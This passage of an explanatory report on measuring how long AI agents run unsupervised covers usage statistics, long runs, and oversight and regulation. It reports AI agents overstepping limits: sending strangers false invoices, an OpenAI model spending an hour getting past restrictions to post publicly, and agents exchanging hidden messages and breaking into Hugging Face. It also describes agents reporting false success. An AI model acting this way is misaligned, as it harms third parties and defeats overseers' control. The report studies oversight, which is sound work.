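Critics also suggested that some of the employees' tasks might be impossible, which would matter a lot at an 80% threshold. If 15% of the tasks were impossible at every length, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% time horizon would be a 94% time horizon on the possible tasks, and GPT-5's figures show how quickly a time horizon shrinks as the threshold rises. Another objection was that Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, might be far ahead of both companies.

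But impossible tasks are part of real work, and employees don't always know in advance which ones they are. A manager deciding what to give an agent would probably find the internal figures more useful, while someone comparing two models would learn more from METR's standard tasks. Naam's evidence is a strong argument against using benchmark time horizons to predict how much of a company's work agents can do, but a weaker one against METR's finding that the models are improving quickly.

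A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

### Time, permission and the cost of failure

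A time horizon doesn't measure what an agent is allowed to do without approval. In METR's tests, an agent works on its own until it finishes or reaches a limit. At a company, the same agent might have to wait for approval before each software installation, and if it asked at 6 p.m., it could spend most of the night waiting.

METR also leaves out how long the agent takes, because that varies greatly with the model provider and METR's agent setup. A user who wants to know when to check back on the agent therefore needs the observed run times.

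The score also doesn't reflect how much harm a failure causes. Two agents that each complete half of all two-hour tasks have the same time horizon, even if one stops and explains the problem when it fails and the other deletes the customer records it was supposed to sort.

The cost of failed runs can decide whether it is worth using an agent at all. Suppose a task takes an employee two hours, an agent has a 50% chance of completing it, and the employee needs 15 minutes to check the result. If the employee redoes the task whenever the agent fails, the average time spent is

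0.25 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 hours

which saves 45 minutes. If checking takes an hour, the agent saves nothing. And if checking takes 15 minutes but each failed run also causes damage that takes four hours to repair, the average rises to 3.25 hours, and the employee would do better to work alone.

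## How long software agents run before a human steps in, 2025 to 2026

The most detailed published data on how long a software agent runs between human interventions is for Claude Code. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from beginning to end, but it can't do so for agents that customers build on its models, because it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session.

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured the length of an agent's turns, each of which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

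Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from their holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. New users could have lowered the figure even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes, and new users then double the number of turns without running any that long. Only one turn in 2,000 would then last more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile would drop. The newsletter Latent Space reports that the actual figure rose again after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

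The length of a turn also depends on how the agent organizes its work. If it divides a job among subagents that work at the same time, the turn gets shorter, even though nobody supervises the agent more closely.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

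These two trends are compatible. A new user who approves each action can prevent a mistake by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt. A user who has approved all actions in advance can prevent a mistake only by stopping the agent while it works.

Experienced users probably intervene much less overall, even though they interrupt more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that each prompt sets off about 10 actions on average. At that rate, a user who approved every action by hand would intervene about 10 times per turn, while one who approved everything automatically and interrupted 9% of turns would intervene about once every 11 turns, or 110 actions.

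Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, but acknowledges that these users may also be doing harder tasks. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so those who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

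Some of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) let agents act without approving each step, but kept certain tools, passwords or sensitive code off-limits.

Users sometimes interrupt agents that don't need help. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the users already had enough help to continue by themselves.

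A turn also ends when the agent asks the user a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access.

An agent that asks good questions can look less autonomous than one that guesses. Suppose a user requests a report on "last year" without saying whether that means the calendar year or the financial year. One agent asks after two minutes, while another picks the wrong year and works for 40 minutes, so the second agent's observed run time is 20 times as long.

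Independent data differ from Anthropic's on how often the agent asks for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 4.5% of turns. The two studies cover different people and may count questions differently. For example, Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes gathering test results, which another researcher might not count as asking for clarification.

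Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They did this after the turn had ended, so turn length doesn't reflect most user corrections.

### Newer logs and other ways of counting

The turn lengths in SWE-chat, which includes data up to September 2026, are similar to Anthropic's. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

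Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on Claude Code data from companies in spring 2026, gives longer times, with a median of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Part of the difference comes from its formula, which adds one minute to every turn, so the lowest possible result is one minute. The formula also includes idle time within a turn.

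*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports how long OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs per day instead of per turn. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. The total can exceed 24 hours because the researchers add together the running times of agents that work at the same time. Three agents working around the clock or nine working for eight hours each would give about the same total, so the figure doesn't mean that any agent ran for 71 hours.

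OpenAI's employees are also unusual users, with no limits on how much they can use the agents. In the week before June 11, about two-thirds of users outside the company never had two Codex turns running at once, while 29% of employees had five or more at some point. Turns needed to overlap for only 30 seconds to count, so this isn't the same as a fan-out of five.

The studies also treat waiting differently. Johnston and colleagues include gaps of up to 30 minutes and remove longer ones, which often occur because the agent is waiting for its user. A 29-minute wait for test results therefore counts as running time, but none of a 31-minute wait does. SyFI's Trace Atlas, a public collection of agent logs, includes time spent waiting for tools and excludes time spent waiting for people. This seems the better rule for measuring unattended running, since nobody has to do anything while a test finishes.

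Counting actions instead of minutes avoids these problems. In Anthropic's later study, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12, with expertise defined as knowledge of the task at hand. In the typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. However, both Anthropic studies measured interactive sessions and left out non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity according to the later study. Jobs that nobody watches are probably more common in non-interactive use.

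### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang." One reason it gives is that the longest Claude Code turns last about 42 minutes of machine time, while METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is nearly five hours of human working time.

A separate analysis gives a rough way to convert an agent's running time into human working time. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as people actually spent, depending on the person and the estimation method. At those rates, 42 minutes corresponds to between about one and nine hours of human work. The conversion is imprecise, partly because it uses the time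 people spent rather than the time the agent ran. Still, METR's five-hour figure is well within the range, so in their longest turns agents may already be using all the autonomy it implies.

Another reason Anthropic gives for thinking that run time depends on more than capability is that the longest turns grew steadily, without a jump at each new model. This suggests that people were gradually trusting the agent more or giving it bigger jobs. Jellyfish Research's data are less smooth. With Claude Opus 4.7, the 99.9th percentile rose above 150 minutes soon after the release, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range. People may have tried their most ambitious jobs on the new model first. If so, the release had little lasting effect, which fits Anthropic's view.

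The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. But Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 during this period, so the August models might not have done as well with fewer interventions. To find out, a company could ask randomly chosen employees to intervene less while using the same model as everyone else, then compare the finished work.

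Some of the caution also seems justified, since Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code agents produced ended up in the versions users saved.

### The longest announced runs

Developers have announced much longer runs than those in the usage data. These runs were specially set up, and most of the longest involved many agents.

| Project and date of announcement | Length | Agents | What checked the work |
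|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Over 30 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Over 24 hours | Not stated | Software tests |
| Web browser, January 2026 | Nearly a week | Hundreds | Another agent |
| C compiler, February 2026 | Two weeks | 16 | An existing compiler and its tests |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | 11 days | Dozens | A proof checker |

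The 30-hour figure has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* says in one sentence that the company observed the model staying focused for that long on complex tasks. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, adds the company's claim that the model built an entire application with "minimal oversight." That could mean one intervention or twenty, and neither account gives readers a way to judge whether the application worked.

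OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) explains more about how a day-long run is possible. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when this model nears the limit, it shortens the record of its work, keeps the most important parts and continues. This removes one reason for a run to end, but the model could still drop something it needs later. OpenAI says the model kept fixing test failures until it succeeded, but still advises developers to review its work before using it. The Decoder points out that OpenAI didn't describe the tasks.

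In 2026, the longest runs were by teams of agents. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had its agents write a web browser of more than a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) described the run as a week without any human intervention. That week was the run time of the whole team, just as Figure AI's 200 hours of package sorting was the run time of a group of robots. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, explains that some agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a "judge" agent then decided whether the project was finished. This check is weak because the judge could easily miss the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the code. Cursor also used agents for over three weeks to move its own software from one programming framework to another. The result passed automated checks, but the company said it still needed careful review.

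In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes using 16 agents to build a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The two-week project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. If all 16 agents had worked continuously, the average session would have lasted about 2.7 hours, so the two-week run consisted of many fairly short sessions.

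Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to find errors in the new compiler (InfoQ, 2026). GCC compiled randomly chosen parts of the Linux kernel, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the result failed, an agent could look for the fault in the parts the new compiler had handled. InfoQ also quotes a commentator who pointed out that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way forward when all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini's description of agents working "without active human intervention" therefore fits the individual sessions better than the project as a whole.

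The eleven-day run produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. The agents rewrote a simplified version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines and used 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, switched them to Prove2Me, a platform his group had helped build. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, the platform keeps a shared tree of mathematical statements and the proofs that link them. The agents used it to see what remained to be proved and find results they could reuse.

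Peng also gave the agents occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. These count as interventions, so the longest stretch without one was shorter than 11 days, but they were very little direction for so much work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the finished proof has none of the placeholders that Lean lets an author use to skip a step.

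Even one prompt can make a large difference to a run. Anthropic reports that in another project, a research version of Claude tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and none worked. An employee who wasn't a mathematician told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, and the project produced a new lower bound related to the hypothesis. The employee contributed no mathematics, but the work would have ended after the 650 failures without the second prompt.

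### Running without getting anything done

An agent can also run for a long time because it has nothing to do. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents, each using a different model, had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each had $300, a computer, an email address and a way to charge customers.

Almost all of the agents spent most of the time in "sleep," a state in which the program pauses until a set time. The agent using a model called Muse slept for over 40 hours at a stretch, longer than either of the runs announced in 2025. That left at most 32 of the 72 hours for work, or 44%. As with the STRANDS robots, its run time is hard to interpret without the share of time spent on tasks.

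The agents that kept busy did more harm than good. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total and earned no money from customers. One of them, using Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped it after recipients complained about spam, and also stopped an agent using Grok 4.5 that had sent invoices and mass emails. Without these interventions, both runs would have lasted longer and harmed more people.

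Counting actions wouldn't have revealed the failure either. The seven agents made 27,053 tool calls, which are requests for actions such as running a command or opening a web page.

Some wasted time comes from faults that the agent never notices. Before that trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* described an agent that ran a small app company for 24 hours. The web browser used up the computer's memory and froze the agent's work for three hours. Bottleneck Labs found no sign in the log that the agent had noticed. Measuring only the time from start to finish would still give the full 24 hours.

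Waiting is common in ordinary software work too. Jellyfish Research looked at a small sample of the longest Claude Code runs and found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests, and another that was only checking something every ten minutes.

Output per turn is a poor guide to output per hour. Jellyfish Research calls long runs more productive, and found that the longest 0.1% of turns led to an average of 0.404 commits (saved changes to the code), about 20 times the 0.020 average for turns below the 90th percentile in length. But the longest turns lasted at least 94 minutes. If the shorter turns averaged two minutes, they produced one commit per 100 minutes of running, while the longest took at least 233 minutes per commit. A commit from a long turn may contain more work, so this doesn't prove that long runs are less efficient.

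Giving an agent a way to stop can shorten a useless run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a coding agent that continued to its limit on a task it couldn't complete by permitted means. During the run, it asked to guess a password. In a second run, the agent could report the problem to a person and did so about halfway to the limit, so the first run counts as more autonomous when autonomy is measured by run time.

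### Failures that nobody notices

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, the software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) argues that many impressive runs continue only because nobody has noticed that the agent failed. He calls this "silent failing." The agent makes a mistake, reports success and builds the next part of the program on top of it. If a person had spotted the mistake, they would have stepped in and the run would have been shorter.

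Small error rates are enough to cause this problem. Suppose a project has 300 steps, each step depends on the ones before it, and the agent gets 1% of the steps wrong without noticing. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole project is right is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

The agent would still finish all 300 steps, and its log would show a long run without any interventions.

Some evidence suggests that such errors are common. Baumann and colleagues scanned code for security flaws and found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. A program with such a flaw can pass its tests and appear to work normally.

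Gorman's argument is weaker where a computer can check the work as it goes. Suppose an automatic checker catches 99% of the errors in the example and the agent redoes those steps correctly. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance that the whole project is right rises to 97%. Repeating steps makes the run longer, but it also makes the result better.

The compiler only partly supports Gorman's argument. Gorman's claim that it didn't work is too harsh, since it can build Linux and, according to InfoQ, passes 99% of a demanding set of GCC's tests. The 1% it fails would still matter to anyone who relied on it. The browser is a better example for Gorman because an agent decided when the browser was finished.

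The Fermat proof is the strongest counterexample. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, so a mistake in one of the 29,500 intermediate theorems couldn't spread unnoticed to the rest. Gorman wrote in October 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the proof, that there was no corroborated evidence of reliable long runs by anyone. One success after several failed attempts doesn't show that long runs are reliable, but it does show that one can produce correct work.

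Proof checkers can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let the security company get Lean to accept a false proof. Lean has two ways of evaluating code, and they gave different answers for the same text. Anything could be proved from the resulting contradiction. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem within hours and the rest within five days. The eleven-day proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't depend on the faulty kind of evaluation.

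A checker also has to check the right thing. Lean could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement, so Anthropic used a separate program to check that the theorem matched the version in Lean's main mathematical library. Most jobs have no agreed reference like this to compare against. For the agents that Bottleneck Labs told to make money, the obvious automatic check was the bank balance, but that would also have gone up if a stranger had paid one of the false invoices.

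## Oversight of long unattended runs in 2026

Bottleneck Labs could stop the agent that was invoicing strangers, but it couldn't recall the invoices the agent had already sent. How closely someone needs to watch an agent depends on how much harm it can do before anyone notices and stops it, and its run time alone doesn't measure that harm.

An agent that acts every ten minutes takes six actions in an hour, while one that acts every six seconds takes 600. Fifty copies of the faster agent take 30,000. The harm an agent can do also depends on what it can access. An agent that can write only to its own scratch folder can do little harm with 30,000 actions, but one with access to a company's mailing list can do a lot with a single action. Some actions are also easier to undo than others. A deleted file may still be in a backup, but an email can't be taken back once someone has read it.

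Anthropic found that autonomy is a poor guide to risk. It had its model Claude rate the autonomy and risk of actions that other companies' software took using its models, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of these may have been simulated.

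### Noticing, deciding and stopping

For a person to prevent permanent harm after an agent has started to go wrong, the following has to hold:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until the harm is irreversible

Detection time runs from the start of the harmful behavior until a human or a monitor notices it. Suppose an agent that tidies a company's shared files starts deleting the wrong ones, and the company keeps deleted files for 24 hours. An employee checks the agent's log every eight hours, needs up to an hour to confirm that the deletions are mistakes, and takes five minutes to stop the agent and restore the files. At most nine hours and five minutes pass between the first wrong deletion and the restoration, which is within the 24-hour limit, so the company loses nothing. If nobody checks between Friday evening and Monday morning, the same mistake can destroy files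 permanently.

The condition doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. The agent would be better supervised during a month-long run with checks every eight hours than during a weekend with no checks.

Car engineers use a similar condition. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, defines a "fault tolerant time interval," which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives as the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that time. *FTTI* (2024), an engineering blog post, gives the example of a car that accelerates when it shouldn't, where the interval is 500 milliseconds. A computer that checks for the fault every 100 milliseconds and needs another 200 to cut the power would react in time, but a driver who needs several seconds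 to take over would not.

Texas Instruments applies the same limit to one of its microcontrollers, which has to detect a fault and enter a safe state before the interval ends. The limit is stricter than one based on irreversible harm, because the interval ends when a hazardous event first becomes possible.

The fault tolerant time interval is also inexact, even when it is given in milliseconds. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but they rely on subjective judgment to say when the hazardous event begins. That judgment is even harder to make about software agents. If an agent publishes a password, the harm might begin when the password appears, when a stranger copies it or when the stranger logs in, which could be months later. A cautious supervisor would assume the earliest of these times.

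A nuclear plant's grace period is how long a safety function continues without any action by the staff. If a tank above a reactor holds enough water to cool it for three days, the operators have three days to arrange another supply. A grace period is similar to a robot's neglect time, but it ends when safety is at risk instead of when performance drops.

Engineers can extend a grace period, for example by building a bigger tank, to give people more time to react. Developers can do the same for an agent by holding each outgoing email for half an hour. Without such a delay, an email is irreversible almost as soon as the agent sends it, so checking afterwards is too late to stop it.

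### Irreversible actions between checks

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude judge each one. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none.

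Suppose an agent makes 10 calls a minute and someone checks on it every 20 minutes. It makes 200 calls between checks, of which about 1.6 are irreversible. Fifty such agents make about 80 irreversible calls between checks.

If irreversible calls occur independently, the chance that one agent reaches the next check without making any is

0.992²⁰⁰ = 20%

To reduce the chance of an irreversible call between checks to 5%, someone would have to check about every 38 seconds.

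Most of these irreversible calls do no harm, since writing to customers may be the agent's job. But if one in 100 is a mistake, the fifty agents make about 19 irreversible mistakes in an eight-hour day.

Few real deployments would match these figures, because the 0.8% is an average over very different kinds of work. If 98% of all calls came from coding agents that never do anything irreversible, and the other 2% came from customer service agents for which 40% of calls are irreversible, the average would still be 0.8%. But each customer service agent would make 80 irreversible calls in 20 minutes, as many as the fifty average agents together.

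Anthropic's sample leans toward software engineering, which accounts for nearly half the calls, and toward jobs with many small steps, because Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents. Anthropic acknowledges that its reassuring averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

Some actions can look reversible when judged in isolation but have effects that can't be undone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it.

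The model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have prevented the post. A monitor following the whole run would have had that hour to detect the attempt. OpenAI also found that each step of a run can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to something nobody would approve. OpenAI paused its staff's access to the model and added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it.

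OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out. The low rating seems to reflect the lucky timeout rather than the harm the command could have done.

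### How many agents can one person review?

The fan-out formula for robots also works for software agents. If each agent runs for 45 minutes and then needs a 15-minute review, one person can manage 1 + 45/15 = 4 agents. At any moment, three are running and one is under review. With 90-minute runs and 30-minute reviews, one person can still manage 4.

Doubling the run time has not saved the reviewer any time, but a mistake at the start of a run can now go unnoticed for 90 minutes instead of 45. At 10 calls a minute, of which an average of 0.8% are irreversible, each run now includes about 7.2 irreversible calls instead of 3.6.

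The reviewer has an average of two seconds per call in both cases. If the company kept reviews at 15 minutes while runs grew to 90, the fan-out would rise to 7 and the reviewer would have one second per call. Each employee would nominally supervise more agents, but only because they checked each one less carefully.

Reviewers look mostly at the finished work. That may be enough for a computer program, which they can test before anyone uses it, but they could miss an email that the agent sent during the run.

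People also seem less involved in the work that is hardest to check. On Anthropic's platform, 87% of calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence, may also bring more of the complex tasks.

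The fan-out formula assumes that the reviewer stays alert, which is unlikely if the agents rarely fail. Bainbridge, drawing on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display where little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, but asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

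As with Uber's test drivers, the problem gets worse as failures get rarer. If one action in 2,000 is harmful and a reviewer checks 200 an hour, the reviewer will see a harmful action about once every ten hours.

A company can measure how alert its reviewers are by planting harmless mistakes among the agents' actions. If a reviewer catches all of 60 planted mistakes, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their miss rate at 5%. The result would apply only to mistakes like the planted ones, and a reviewer who knew about the test might be unusually careful.

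### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of how long their activity continued before the company understood it:

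| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages, and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and its repairs also erase the messages |
| July 8 | Agents start exchanging messages again |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
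| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face |

Detection took eight days if the harm began with the break-in, or 68 days if it began with the first message. Both figures leave out that one of OpenAI's teams had seen some of the behavior within about two or three weeks. The people who led the response in July didn't know how significant the messages were. Much of the delay therefore came after someone had noticed, when the information should have reached people who could decide to stop the tests.

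Hugging Face noticed the break-in sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company detected it earlier that week, so detection took about five days at most. By then, the agents had spent a weekend spreading through several groups of its servers.

The agents produced too much activity for people to follow as it happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take a person 194 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

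Hugging Face also used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. AI can shorten detection time, but people then depend on a second system that can make mistakes.

Limiting each agent's run time might not have prevented the attack. Agents left information for others to use, so work could continue after the agent that began it had stopped. Even with a one-hour limit per agent, a series of agents could have worked for days. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, but OpenAI's timeline shows other agents still gaining access to new systems a week later.

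OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, and a monitor may do less well against behavior nobody has seen before. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

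For the most severe alerts, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine goes ahead if the operator says nothing. Even so, if 700 agents each took 10 actions a minute, they would take 210,000 actions before the deadline. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

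The 30-minute rule also works only if severe alerts are rare. Fifty agents making 10 calls a minute make 30,000 an hour. If a monitor flagged one call in 1,000, it would produce 30 alerts an hour, enough to keep 15 people busy if each took half an hour to investigate.

### Limits on duration and duties to supervise

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and limit how long other autonomous weapons can operate (ICRC, 2026). The treaty would also limit the area and scale of their use and the types of target, and would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene in time and deactivate them.

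How long the weapon runs matters even if it works perfectly, because the situation around it changes. A road that is empty at noon may have a school bus on it at three. But a time limit would achieve little without the other limits, since an army could release a hundred drones for ten minutes each.

Governments have not agreed to any such limits. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week of talks in Geneva ended on November 21 with countries agreeing to two more years of discussion. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Activists said most countries supported work toward a treaty, and accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. The convention governing the talks requires consensus,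 so any one country can prevent an agreement.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems but doesn't limit how long they run. These duties will start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to monitor it, notice when something is wrong, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

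The article therefore covers detecting, deciding and stopping, but doesn't explicitly require all three to be finished before the harm is irreversible. A system could have a working stop button that people usually press too late. A regulator might well conclude that such a system lacks the effective oversight the article requires, but would have to judge this case by case.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical characteristics, requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt uses such as policing and border control. If each person misses one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, together they will miss one in 100. But if both tend to trust the system, they may miss the same ones, and the second check adds little.

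The Act calls this tendency automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it, but awareness doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias between providers and the companies that use their systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic warning that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

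AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, says in a non-binding guide to the EU AI Act that letting people intervene in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, but that a system needs more verification and governance when it has less human oversight. In one of its examples, a faulty sensor causes an AI system to recommend the wrong dose of insulin, and the patient injects it without a doctor checking it. A weekly review of the system's log would not catch the error before the injection.

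Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers to ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Its main evidence is that experienced Claude Code users shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent. This shows how people choose to supervise agents, but not whether their way is safer, and Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. Anthropic also sells agents, so it would benefit from lighter rules.

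*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control. Requiring approval lets a person stop an action before it happens, which is the only chance to prevent harm that is immediately irreversible. The case for approval is weaker when an agent makes hundreds of harmless changes that its user can undo, because the user may stop reading the requests and approve a harmful one along with the rest.

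Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would largely answer both objections. At Anthropic's average rate, the fifty agents would request 240 approvals an hour instead of 30,000. If each took a minute, the company would need four people instead of 500. But someone would have to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, and could easily have left OpenAI's public post off the list.
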